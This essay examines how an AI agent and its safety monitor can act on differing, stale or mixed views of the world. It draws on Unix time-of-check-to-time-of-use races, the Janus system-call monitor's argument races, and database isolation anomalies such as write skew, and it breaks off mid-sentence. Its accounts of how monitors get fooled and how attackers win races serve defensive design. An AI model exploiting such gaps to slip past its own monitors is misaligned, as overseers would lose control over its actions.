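# When an agent and its safety monitor see different versions of the world

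## What the agent, its monitor and the world each hold to be true

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by running commands, calling other programs (its "tools"), filling in web pages or operating a desktop. These actions can delete files or spend money, so the people who deploy agents often add a monitor that decides whether an action may go ahead. The monitor may be a ten-line program, a policy service that a whole company shares, a second language model, or a person who clicks "approve".

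The agent and the monitor each decide based on what they have read, which may differ from what the other has read and from the state of the world when the action takes effect. A monitor with a sensible rule and no bugs can therefore approve a harmful action even if nobody has deceived it. Operating systems and databases had this problem decades before AI agents did, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from those fields.

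Differences between what the agent and its monitor believe matter more now because agents work for long stretches without review, sometimes for hundreds of steps (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, *Kairos*, 2026). In teams of agents, one agent can also check the preconditions for an action while another carries it out. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), the agent that acts then has no independent way to tell whether the preconditions held.

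### The agent's loop and the places for a monitor

An agent works in a loop. It observes something, decides what to do, acts, and takes the result as its next observation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematics for acting on incomplete information. At step t the system is in some true state sₜ, which the agent never receives in full. What the agent has is a history of observations o and actions a, and from that history it forms a belief

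bₜ(s) = Pr(sₜ = s | o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

which gives a probability to every state s that the system might be in. The agent chooses its action from bₜ, and the action lands on sₜ. (A language model computes no such distribution explicitly. The running transcript it works from stands in for one.)

The authoritative state is the set of facts in the system where an action takes effect. When an agent deletes a file, that system is the disk. A catalogue of the disk's contents is only a record, and it can differ from what is on the disk. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes a proof check before every agent action, treats it as a separate failure when an agent changes the world but the recorded state stays the same.

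An agent's or monitor's view is whatever it has read of the authoritative state. A view may be old or partial, or it may combine readings from different times. A view whose values all belong to one moment is a snapshot, which can also be old.

The commit point is the last moment when anything can still prevent the effect. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, call nearly the same thing the execution boundary. Finding it in a real system can take work. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) assumes, as theorists of concurrent systems do, that each accepted operation has one well-defined point between the request and the reply. The gap is the time between the reading a decision is based on and the commit point.

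Most guards on an agent's tools act before the action: the agent names a tool and its arguments, and the guard allows or refuses the call. Hempel and colleagues object that such a monitor covers only the actions an agent declares, so it misses a script that the agent writes and then runs. Checking this early also tends to lengthen the gap between the check and the action, especially when the monitor is a person who doesn't reply right away.

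A monitor can instead run at the commit point. Hempel and colleagues put theirs there, on the principle that a monitor only has to act before an effect becomes irreversible. Even there, a monitor can base its decision on outdated information, for example if it relies on facts it looked up an hour earlier.

After the agent acts, a monitor can still raise an alarm, reverse what is reversible and block the next step, but it can no longer prevent the action. It can also find out what the action did, which no earlier check establishes. Wu and colleagues state that the valid use of a permission does not prove that the outside action completed correctly.

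### A permitted deletion that leaves no backup

Suppose a server holds two backups of one database, Monday's and Tuesday's, and disk space is short. The agent is allowed to delete a backup if a newer one exists. At 01:55 it lists the backups and proposes to delete Monday's. At 01:56 the monitor finds Tuesday's backup and gives permission. The agent finishes another task first. At 02:00 a nightly job clears the temporary storage, including Tuesday's backup, which someone had put there. At 02:05 the agent deletes Monday's backup, leaving the database with none.

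At 01:56 the monitor confirmed that Tuesday's backup existed and gave the agent permission to act. When the agent acted nine minutes later, the backup no longer existed. This is stale authorization, which means acting on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed. Programmers call the underlying fault TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers study TOCTOU faults separately from attacks on the protocol agents use to call tools, although Rashidi regards both as one problem of validating state.

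A second check at 02:04 would have saved the backup, but only by luck, because the nightly job could equally have run between that check and the deletion. To close the gap, the storage system has to test the condition and remove the file in one indivisible step. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) defines that step as a function F(s, a) = (d, s′), which takes a state and a proposed action and returns the decision and the next state together, so the environment cannot act in between. The paper treats this indivisibility as an axiom, so engineers still have to build a server that satisfies it.

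### Four differences between views

The backup was lost because the facts changed after the monitor had read them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent's memory, where a remembered object or map entry goes stale when the world changes and no new observation corrects it.

A monitor can allow for this. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a "knowledge monitor", which keeps the set of all system states compatible with its observations and counts a property as known only if it holds in every one. If the set allows for other programs deleting files, then by 02:05 it includes states with Tuesday's backup and states without it, so the condition for the deletion no longer counts as known. A designer who didn't know about the nightly job would have left out the states without the backup.

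Identity problems arise when a name comes to refer to something else. Suppose the server names its backups by position, so that backup.1 is always the newest and backup.2 the one before. The monitor permits the agent to delete backup.2, which is Monday's copy. At 02:00 the nightly job drops Monday's copy, renames Tuesday's to backup.2, and starts writing a new backup.1. The permitted command then deletes Tuesday's copy while the new backup is only half written. Checking the names again just before the deletion would not have revealed the change, because backup.1 and backup.2 would both still be there. Tying the permission to the file itself, through a fingerprint of its contents or an identifier that the system never reuses, helps prevent this.

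The monitor's limited scope can lead to harm even if nothing changes. Tuesday's backup might be incremental, meaning that it holds only what changed since Monday. A newer backup then exists both before and after the agent deletes Monday's, but it is useless without Monday's, and the monitor never read that it was incremental.

No monitor reads everything, so it helps to know how much is enough. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a condition. Let Req(a) be the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as requested by action a, and Eff(S, a) the set that the action actually produces in the full state S. The monitor's view may be far poorer than S, as long as

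Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).

With the incremental backup the condition fails. The monitor verified that Monday's file would disappear; the actual effects include the ruin of Tuesday's.

A tool's reply often leaves out part of what the tool did. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for checking an agent's record of state changes, which warn that a tool may report only that it succeeded, omit stored fields or conceal side effects. The monitor also can't safely rely on the agent's own summary of the situation. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that when a feature is irrelevant to reward, that is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. For example, an agent trying to free disk space has little reason to note which backups depend on others.

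Mixture is the hardest of the four to spot because each reading is correct. Suppose a restore needs two files, the data and the key that decrypts it. The monitor finds the data file at 01:58, and the nightly job removes it at 02:00. At 02:01 another program stores the key, which was late, and the monitor finds that too. It concludes that Tuesday's backup is complete, although the server never held both files at once. A snapshot from either time would have shown one file missing. Databases offer this kind of protection in grades called isolation levels. A snapshot prevents mixture but doesn't solve the problem of age, because even a snapshot containing both files wouldn't show a later deletion.

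### The reference monitor and the state it reads

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, gives the classic account of what a monitor must be like. It deals with shared computers on which people with different security clearances run their own programs, and any of those people might be hostile. It proposes a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs in the rows, the things they might access in the columns, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

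Anderson required the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the supervisor, the part of the operating system that handles input and output on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the mechanism would fail the third requirement, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

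The monitor in the backup example meets all three requirements if every deletion goes through it and the agent cannot alter it, since its only logic is a test for whether a file exists. It still allows the last backup to be deleted, because none of the requirements specifies which state the check must read. The report's section on what the concept leaves out covers proof of users' identity, physical security, protected communications and working hardware, but not whether the facts the monitor checks are up to date.

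That omission probably mattered little in 1972. Anderson's mechanism mostly used facts stored in its own table, and the hardware the report favoured could check a reference as the program made it. But an agent's monitor relies on facts that other programs can change, and the check may run on one company's machine while the action takes effect on another's.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) assumes complete mediation, which is Anderson's "always invoked", and separately assumes "authentic state", meaning that nobody can forge the grants and records the monitor uses. Authentic state may still be out of date, since a genuine record can be a week old. The paper therefore treats it as a separate attack when a monitor accepts an effect after the policy state behind it has gone stale.

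In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority for every access to every object. They expected that designers would want to save time by remembering the results of earlier checks. They advised scepticism about this, because the system must update those results if someone's authority changes.

The permission of 01:56 is a remembered result of this kind. Read strictly, the rule covers only changes of authority, as when an owner withdraws a right. Nobody withdrew anything from the agent, but a fact on which its permission rested changed. For agents, the rule must be wider, so that a change in any such fact cancels the permission. This creates a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder noticed in the case of an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may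 be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may seriously damage the work.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce at all if it watches a program step by step and halts it just before a violation. Three conditions turn out to be necessary:

- The policy must judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
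- Once a run has broken the policy, no continuation may mend it.
- Every run that breaks the policy must do so after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. "Every customer who pays gets served" is not, because in any unfinished run the customer might still be served later, and halting the program wouldn't get them served. The monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

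"The agent never deletes the last backup" meets all three conditions. The bad thing is one identifiable step, and halting the agent before it would be enough. The example violates Schneider's explicit assumption that the monitor's input corresponds to the real execution and is correct and complete. Tuesday's backup was removed from the server at 02:00, but that event never reached the monitor.

A full record of the agent's actions would not have shown the monitor the nightly job. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) lets the monitor read the entire trace, which consists of the messages between the agent and its user, its tools and other agents. The job sends the agent no message, so it would not appear in the trace.

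Monitors that can hold an action back and release it later can enforce somewhat more than those that can only halt the agent, and Hempel and colleagues rely on this. Such a monitor still needs to learn of the 02:00 removal before it releases the deletion. People usually want a stronger rule, that the server must always have a backup, and perfect information about the agent and the disk would not be enough to enforce it. The agent could properly delete Monday's copy at 01:57, with Tuesday's in place, and the nightly job would remove Tuesday's three minutes later. To enforce the stronger rule, the monitor must also be able to stop the nightly job.

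## Unix: checking one thing and using another

Nobody meant any harm in the backup example, but the same fault can be exploited deliberately. Programmers on Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, have known about it since at least the late 1980s. Several people may share a Unix machine, and one of them may gain by changing a file after a program has checked it but before the program uses it.

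### A file name that changes its meaning

A program reads or writes a file by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally applies the rights of whoever started the program. Some programs need more rights than their users have, so Unix lets a program's owner mark it "setuid", which makes it run with the owner's rights no matter who starts it. Many setuid programs belong to root, the administrator's account, which can open practically any file.

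Such a program sometimes has to hold itself back. Several versions of xterm, which provides a terminal window, could save a record of the session in a file that the user named. With root's rights xterm could have overwritten any file on the machine, so it first had to find out whether the user could have written to that file unaided. Since 1979 Unix has had a system call for this purpose, named access. The program calls access with the file's name and, if the answer is yes, calls open with the same name. The fault then looks like this:

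1. The program calls access on /tmp/X. The name refers to an ordinary file of the user's, and the kernel reports that the user may write to it.
2. Another program makes /tmp/X refer to /etc/passwd, the system's list of accounts.
3. The program calls open on /tmp/X. The kernel now applies root's rights, so the call succeeds, and the program writes to the list of accounts.

The kernel returned the correct result both times, but the same name referred to the user's own file when `access` checked it and to the list of accounts when the program wrote to it.

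In 1996 Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, defined a TOCTOU flaw as an action that relies on a checked characteristic of an object when the object no longer has that characteristic. They call the xterm case a binding flaw, because the program wrongly assumes that a name stays bound to one object. The characteristic can be a file's type as well as a permission. The mail program binmail checked that a mailbox was an ordinary file before adding a letter to it with root's rights. If the mailbox became a link to another file after the check, binmail added the letter to that file instead.

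Names are unreliable because a path is a set of directions. To find /tmp/X, the kernel starts at the top directory, looks up "tmp" there, and then looks up "X" in that directory. It does this afresh for every call. Any step may also lead to a symbolic link, an entry that contains another path for the kernel to follow. Bishop and Dilger work out what this means for trust. Let I be the interval between the check and the use, and let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can change what o refers to during I. Then for a file f inside directories d₁ to dₙ,

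w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". A single directory that an untrusted user can alter makes the whole path unreliable, however well the system protects the file at the end of it.

A "trusted" user here is one who will not alter the binding during the interval. The user's intentions don't matter, so the harmless nightly job that renamed the backups would be untrusted.

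A flaw is therefore exploitable only if the program leaves an interval between check and use and the environment lets somebody take advantage of it. Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that scans a program's source code for pairs of calls that use the same path, and it found a previously unknown flaw. The tool reports only the intervals. A person then has to judge, for each machine, whether anyone could change the names involved, since the same program may be safe on one system and flawed on another. Similarly, reviewers of an agent's monitor can find the gap by reading the monitor's code, but they have to know what else runs on the server to tell whether the gap matters.

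### Repeated checks

An obvious response is to check more often. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that this cannot give certainty with the ordinary Unix calls. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The program can find out whether the user has access only by way of the file's path, and not by inspecting a file that is already open.
- No call checks access and, in the same step, returns a fixed reference to the file.
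- The attacker can win every race, which means making a change between any two of the program's calls.

The proof represents the program's calls as a string of a's and o's, where a is a call that checks access and o is any other call. The attacker can put a permitted file in place just before each a and a forbidden one just after it, whatever the order of the calls. Every check then finds the permitted file and succeeds. Every other call finds the same forbidden file, so the program can't detect an inconsistency by comparing those results. Dean and Hu point out that the argument also applies to other systems in which nobody can check a thing and acquire it in one step. That includes a system where a monitor looks up a backup by name and an agent later deletes it by name.

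Dean and Hu measured how often an attacker wins the race against plain access-then-open. In a million attempts each, the attacker succeeded 14 times on a FreeBSD machine with one processor, 1,316 times on an old Sun workstation, and 117,573 times on a Solaris machine with two processors, where two programs can run at the same time.

This suggested a defence for programs that can't rely on a changed kernel. After the first access and open, the program goes through k more rounds. In each it calls access and open again and confirms that the file it has just opened is the same one as before. An attacker now needs the permitted file at every access and the forbidden file at every open. That makes 2k + 2 calls with 2k + 1 spaces between them, and the attacker has to win a race in each space. If the chance of winning one race is p, and the races are independent, the chance of winning them all is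 about

p²ᵏ⁺¹.

If k = 7, the attacker must win 15 races. With p = 0.1, which is close to the rate on the Solaris machine, the chance of winning all 15 is 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. A million attempts on the FreeBSD machine took about 13 hours. At that speed, an attacker would need roughly one and a half million years to expect one success.

Under normal conditions, one extra round stopped every attack that Dean and Hu tried. To get measurable results, they added short random pauses to the program, which made the races easy to win. Of 100,000 attempts on Linux, 99,992 succeeded with no extra round, 43,479 with one and 550 with five. This decline is much as the formula predicts.

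The formula's weak point is its assumption that the races are independent, which Dean and Hu themselves described as unrealistic. They thought the greatest threat was an attacker who kept in step with the program and so knew when to act in every round. If p rises to 0.99, the chance of winning all 15 races is 86%. They recommended random delays to prevent this, but the delays were not enough. In a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) described an attack that succeeded against the defence with very high probability, and they also broke a stronger randomised version. An attacker who could win one race could win the rest too. They concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access`.

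Dean and Hu's attacker puts the permitted file back before each check, but the nightly job never did this with Tuesday's backup, so a later check still helps against accidents of that kind. It may add almost nothing against someone who can time the changes, and a probability calculated by assuming that failures are independent will make the defense look far safer than it is.

### Repairs that lasted

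The theorem also indicates where a real repair has to come from, because a repair must break one of its assumptions.

When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file handle, which Unix calls a file descriptor. This number refers to the open file itself, even if another program later renames the file or gives its old name to something else. Bishop and Dilger conclude that no binding flaw can arise between two calls if both use the handle, or if the first call turns the name into the handle that the second one uses. A careful program therefore opens the file first and then uses the handle to inspect it.

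Inspecting an open file through its handle isn't always enough to tell whether a user may access it. In Unix, that right depends on the directories along the path as well as on the file, and the standard call that inspects an open file reports only the file's own permissions. The kernel has to check the whole path while it opens the file. A setuid program can have the kernel check the user's rights by switching to them just before it calls open, which is the alternative to the access call that Ubuntu's manual gives. The open call then returns either a handle or a refusal, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier check that may be out of date.

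This was possible in 2004 as well, but Dean and Hu had set it aside because the calls for switching rights differ between versions of Unix and can fail silently. They thought it somewhat better for the program to start a helper that permanently gives up its extra rights, opens the file and passes the handle back. They also describe two kernel changes by other researchers. In one, the kernel records which names a program has found to be unused, and a later attempt to open one fails if a file has since appeared under that name. The other, in which the kernel suspends the program that interfered, is the nearest Unix equivalent of a monitor that can stop the nightly job.

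Sometimes the program has permission to open a file but must stay inside one directory, for example when it unpacks files from a stranger. An older option makes open refuse a symbolic link, but only at the last step of the path, so a link earlier in the path still redirects the program. Linux 5.6 added a call whose options apply to every step. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, one option makes the lookup fail if any step leads outside a directory the program specifies by handle, and another rejects all symbolic links. The kernel applies these rules as it follows the path and returns a handle to the file it reached.

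If something moves during the lookup and the kernel can't rule out that the path has left the directory, the call fails and the program may try again. Uncertainty leads to refusal, as it does with a knowledge monitor. But a program that bans symbolic links everywhere can stop working for no good reason, because they are common on ordinary systems and a new release may put one where there was none before.

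A handle also fixes only which file a program uses, so another program may rewrite the file's contents while the handle stays open. Bishop and Dilger distinguish this kind of change, to the object itself, from a change in what a name refers to. Rewritten contents hardly matter to a program that is about to overwrite the file, but they matter a great deal to one that will follow instructions in it. A monitor that approves the text of a script therefore needs a copy that nobody else can alter, as well as a handle to the right file.

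### A monitor that reads a different copy

In the cases so far, the privileged program does its own checking. A monitor for an untrusted program has to be separate from that program. System calls seem like a good place to check what the program does, since it needs them for almost everything it does to files and networks. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) reports on several years of work on Janus, a monitor that checks system calls. When a program makes a sensitive call, a small addition to the kernel suspends the program and notifies Janus, which runs as an ordinary process outside the kernel. Janus reads the details of the call, compares them with a policy and tells the kernel whether to allow it. The kernel then carries out the call or returns an error.

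When a program passes a number, such as a handle, in a system call, the number travels in the processor's registers and the kernel copies it at once. To open a file, the program has to give a path, which is text, so it passes only the address in its own memory where the text begins. Janus reads the text at that address to decide whether to allow the call, and the kernel reads it again just before opening the file.

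Between the two readings, another part of the same program may overwrite the argument. Many programs run several threads, which are streams of work that share one memory, and suspending the thread that made the call doesn't suspend the others. Janus may therefore read the path correctly as /tmp/foo and approve it, only for the kernel to open a file of passwords. Garfinkel calls this an argument race.

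Janus's developers fixed this by copying the text into kernel memory when the call arrives and making both Janus and the kernel use that copy. The fix accounted for about a quarter of the code added to the kernel, which totaled fewer than 2,000 lines.

Even a shared copy of the path can lead to a different file by the time the kernel follows it. The team considered forbidding programs to create links to protected files, then forbidding them to create or rename links at all, and then refusing to open anything through a link. Each time they found another way for a path to change, such as a link in a directory higher up. Garfinkel doubted that any set of prohibitions would solve the problem in general. One alternative that showed promise in early experiments was a proxy, a trusted process that opens files on the program's behalf. A proxy also removes the argument race, because the same process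 checks the text of the path and uses it.

Janus could go wrong even without a race. One policy allowed a web server to accept connections on a certain port over one network protocol, TCP, but not another, UDP. Janus recorded the protocol of each socket (a program's endpoint for network traffic) when the program created it, and used this record for later checks. The developers had overlooked a call that makes an existing socket number refer to a different socket. After such a call, a number recorded as TCP referred to a UDP socket in the kernel, and Janus approved a connection that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and several other people read it over the years without finding the mistake.

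The fix was to query the kernel each time. Garfinkel advises keeping no copy of the system's state in the monitor if the system can supply it, and basing each decision on as few facts as possible. This advice is relevant to agents because designers may be tempted to have a monitor infer which files exist from the commands an agent has issued so far. Querying the kernel doesn't close the gap, because if two threads share their sockets, one thread can still change a socket after Janus has received a correct answer. Janus did not support multithreaded programs.

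A monitor can also create a mismatch by refusing a call. Some programs start with root's rights and soon make a call to give them up. If the monitor blocks that call, the program should detect the error and stop, but Garfinkel found several common programs that didn't check for it. They kept running, so code written to run without root's rights ran with them. Garfinkel therefore recommends that a monitor either allow such calls or end the program. Similarly, an agent may continue as though a blocked step had succeeded if the step returns an unclear error.

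Other monitors of this type shared Janus's weakness. In 2007, Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* that three of them had timing faults that let a program gain privileges or keep its actions out of the audit record.

Linux can still pass system calls to a separate process. Its system-call filter, seccomp, runs inside the kernel and can't read text stored at an address passed in a call, so it can forward the call to a supervisor that can. The supervisor may tell the kernel to continue with the call. According to the manual page, *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions", because the program's memory may change while the supervisor is checking the call. A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or some other mechanism would block an unsafe version of it anyway.

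The supervisor is meant to carry out the request itself. It reads the path, opens the file with its own rights and places the resulting handle in the program, so the kernel never rereads the program's copy of the path. The supervisor must still be sure whose memory it is reading, because the kernel identifies the requesting thread by a number, and if that thread ends, an unrelated one may receive the same number. According to the manual page, the supervisor must therefore first open the requester's memory and then confirm that the request is still waiting. It must confirm this again after reading the memory and before using what it read, because the program can abandon the call at any time.

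### Checks beside the object

Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, put the check inside the kernel. They rejected the system call boundary as a place for a general monitor, partly because checks there are not free of races. Their framework adds hooks, which are points where the kernel calls a policy module to decide whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given kernel object. A hook comes after the kernel has turned the path into an inode, its internal record of a file, and just before it uses that inode. Changing the name at that point can't redirect the operation.

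Their example of creating a directory shows how close together the check and the action can be. The kernel locks the parent directory and runs its own checks. It then calls the hook, creates the new directory if the module allows it, and releases the lock. Any other program that needs the lock has to wait until then. For one kind of action, this comes close to the indivisible step that *Atomic Decision Boundaries* takes as an axiom.

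The arrangement requires small changes to the kernel. Most hooks can only refuse what the kernel was about to allow. The framework also adds fields to files and other objects so that a module can store its own security information there. It provides no locking for these fields, so a module that handles them carelessly could still base a decision on old data.

A hook in this position solves the problem of identity, and it suits rules about the object being accessed, such as "this program may not write to this file". But the backup rule concerns two files. When the agent deletes Monday's backup, a hook would receive the right inode, and the module could check that Tuesday's backup exists. But Tuesday's backup was in temporary storage, and a lock on Monday's directory does not stop another program from removing it between the check and the deletion. To enforce the rule, the system would have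 to keep both files unchanged until the deletion was complete.

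## Databases: what a decision may assume about the data it read

The backup rule was hard to enforce on Unix because it concerns two files. Databases often deal with rules about several facts. A bank may require two accounts to have a positive combined balance, and a hospital may require at least one doctor on call.

A database lets a program group several reads and writes into a transaction. A transaction ends with a commit, which makes all its changes take effect together, or with an abort, which discards them. The database can withhold the changes until the commit, so for effects inside the database, the commit is also the commit point.

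A database runs many transactions at the same time, and the isolation level determines what each can see of the others. The strongest level is serializable, which requires the result to be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. This is useful because, as Ports and Grittner (2012) explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, a programmer who can show that each transaction keeps a rule when it runs alone then knows that it also keeps the rule when it runs alongside any mix of the others. The same would be true of a monitor that checked its condition and made the change in one serializable transaction.

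Weaker levels are faster because fewer transactions have to wait or restart. PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, uses a weaker level called read committed by default.

### What each level lets through

The 1992 standard for SQL, the usual language for querying databases, defined its isolation levels mainly by which of three anomalies they prevent. In *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) showed that the wording was ambiguous, and that a database could prevent all three anomalies and still produce a result that running the transactions one at a time, in any order, could not. They added more anomalies and worked out which levels allow them.

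| Anomaly | What happens | Read committed | Repeatable read | Snapshot isolation | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty read | A transaction reads a change that another has not yet committed and may discard | No | No | No | No |
| Non-repeatable read | Another transaction changes an item after the first has read it, so a second reading would differ | Possible | No | No | No |
| Lost update | Two transactions calculate new values from the same old one, and the later write erases the earlier | Possible | No | No | No |
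| Read skew | A transaction reads one item before, and a related item after, another transaction changes both | Possible | No | No | No |
| Phantom | A transaction searches for items that meet a condition, and another changes which items meet it | Possible | Possible | Sometimes | No |
| Write skew | Two transactions read the same facts, write different items and together break a rule | Possible | No | Possible | No |

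One of their examples starts with 50 in each of two accounts. One transaction reads 50 from the first account. Another transaction then moves 40 from the first account to the second and commits. The first transaction now reads 90 from the second account and gets a total of 140, although the accounts held 100 between them before and after the transfer. As with the data file and its key, the reader has combined a value from before the change with one from after it.

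Snapshot isolation prevents it by letting each transaction read from a single snapshot. Each transaction has a start time s and a commit time c. For every item, it reads the last version that other transactions committed before s, plus any changes of its own. Two transactions overlap if

s₁ < c₂ and s₂ < c₁,

and overlapping transactions may not both change the same item. The first to commit succeeds and the other has to abort, so this rule goes by the name "first committer wins". It prevents lost updates.

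The table lists phantoms under snapshot isolation as "sometimes" possible because the level rules them out in only one sense. A transaction that repeats a search always gets the same result, but a rule about a set of items can still be broken. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a list of tasks that may not total more than eight hours. Two transactions each find seven hours of tasks and each add a one-hour task. Both commit because they inserted different items, and the total becomes nine hours.

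The same isolation level name can mean different things in different databases. PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" is snapshot isolation, so it allows write skew, while the repeatable read in the table does not. Ports and Grittner noted in 2012 that users who asked Oracle's database for "serializable" also got snapshot isolation. Anyone building a monitor on a database therefore has to find out what the level does in that product.

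Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, gave definitions that don't depend on how a database is built. They use a graph with an arrow from transaction T to transaction U whenever U has to come after T in any equivalent one-at-a-time order. There are three possible reasons for an arrow:

- U read something that T wrote.
- U replaced something that T wrote.
- U replaced something that T had read, so T didn't see U's change.

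The third kind is a read-write dependency. If the arrows form a cycle, no order fits, because some transaction would have to come before itself. Serializability forbids every cycle. Read committed forbids only cycles with no read-write dependencies. Snapshot isolation also forbids cycles with exactly one read-write dependency, but it allows those with two or more, the simplest of which is write skew.

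### Two doctors on call

Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, illustrate write skew with a hospital that needs at least one doctor on duty in every shift. In Ports and Grittner's version, Alice and Bob are both on call and both want to leave. For each of them, a transaction counts the doctors on call and removes one if there are at least two. Under snapshot isolation this can happen:

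1. Alice's transaction starts. Its snapshot contains two doctors on call.
2. Bob's transaction starts. Alice's has not committed, so this snapshot also contains two.
3. Alice's transaction counts two, marks Alice as off call and commits.
4. Bob's transaction counts two, marks Bob as off call and commits.

Now nobody is on call. If the transactions had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have counted only one doctor on call and stopped.

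The database allowed step 4 because first committer wins compares only what overlapping transactions wrote. Alice's transaction wrote Alice's row and Bob's wrote Bob's row, so there was no conflict. The problem is that Bob's transaction had read Alice's row before Alice's transaction changed it, and the rule ignores reads. In Adya's graph, each transaction has a read-write dependency on the other, and these two dependencies form a cycle.

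Checking after the change instead of before it doesn't help. In Cahill and colleagues' version, each transaction takes a doctor off duty, counts those left, and aborts if there are none. Each sees its own change but not the other's, so each counts one remaining doctor and commits. The same failure can occur even if neither transaction reads everything the rule covers. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives a smaller case in which one transaction reads x and writes y while the other reads y and writes x.

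Suppose a catalogue in a database controls which backups a server keeps, and a backup may be deleted as long as another remains. One agent removes Monday's backup from the catalogue because Tuesday's is there, while another agent removes Tuesday's because Monday's is there. The server could then lose both backups, even if each agent's monitor read a perfect snapshot of the database before approving the removal.

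Someone can also cause write skew on purpose. In an example on the PostgreSQL wiki, a bank allows a withdrawal if the customer's accounts together cover it. A customer with $500 in each of two accounts requests $900 from each account at the same time. At PostgreSQL's repeatable read level, both withdrawals can succeed because the bank checks each one against the original $1,000 total.

Programmers can repair individual cases while keeping snapshot isolation. A transaction can lock the rows it reads as if it were going to change them, or the programmer can add a row that every such transaction must update, such as one for the whole shift, so that "first committer wins" applies. If the database can express the rule as a constraint, it will enforce the rule at any isolation level. A foreign key, a common constraint, can stop a program from deleting a row that other rows refer to. If the backups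 had been rows in a database, a foreign key could have protected Monday's backup when Tuesday's was incremental and depended on it.

*Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on a distributed database from Amazon, reports that customers have built correct applications using locks and tables designed to force conflicts between transactions. They needed these methods because the system offers only snapshot isolation. According to the paper, the most important practical effect of write skew is that it limits which business rules transactions can enforce.

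These repairs depend on someone finding every dangerous combination. The Wisconsin court system, where Grittner worked, had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries, and some of its data concerned arrest warrants. Ports and Grittner judged it infeasible to analyse how all the queries interact and keep that analysis current. Queries typed in by hand are harder still, because nobody can analyse them in advance. An agent that writes its own queries poses the same difficulty more often.

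### A report that fits no order

A monitor often only reads. *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004) shows that a transaction can go wrong even when it changes nothing and reads everything from one snapshot.

Their example has two accounts, X and Y, which both start at 0. A deposit adds 20 to Y. A withdrawal takes 10 from X, plus a fee of 1 if the withdrawal makes the combined balance negative. A third transaction reads both balances for a report.

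1. The withdrawal starts and reads X = 0 and Y = 0.
2. The deposit sets Y to 20 and commits.
3. The report starts, reads X = 0 and Y = 20, and commits.
4. The withdrawal, which still has Y at 0 in its snapshot, charges the fee, sets X to −11 and commits.

The final balances, X = −11 and Y = 20, are valid on their own, because the bank would get them by processing the withdrawal before the deposit. But in that order, any report showing Y = 20 would also show X = −11. If the deposit came first, the report could show X = 0 and Y = 20, but the withdrawal would then have incurred no fee and X would have ended at −10. So no order produces both the report and the final balances.

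A monitor that saw the same snapshot as the report would find a total of 20 and conclude that a withdrawal of 10 could no longer incur a fee. It would be wrong because the withdrawal was already under way. The snapshot was up to date when it was taken and contained only committed values, so it did not show the withdrawal.

Ports and Grittner describe a similar case with a day's receipts. Each new receipt gets the number of the current batch. At the end of the day, one transaction increments the batch number, and another then adds up the closed batch. A transaction that began adding a receipt before the close can still commit after the total is computed, putting the receipt in the old batch. A monitor that approved a payment based on that total would have relied on a figure that later changed.

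### How PostgreSQL detects the danger

Cahill and colleagues proposed a way for the database itself to prevent these anomalies, so that nobody has to analyse the programs. Their method, serializable snapshot isolation, runs transactions on snapshots as before but keeps track of read-write dependencies between overlapping transactions. It relies on a theorem from earlier work by Fekete and others: every cycle that snapshot isolation allows contains two such dependencies in a row,

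T₁ → T₂ → T₃,

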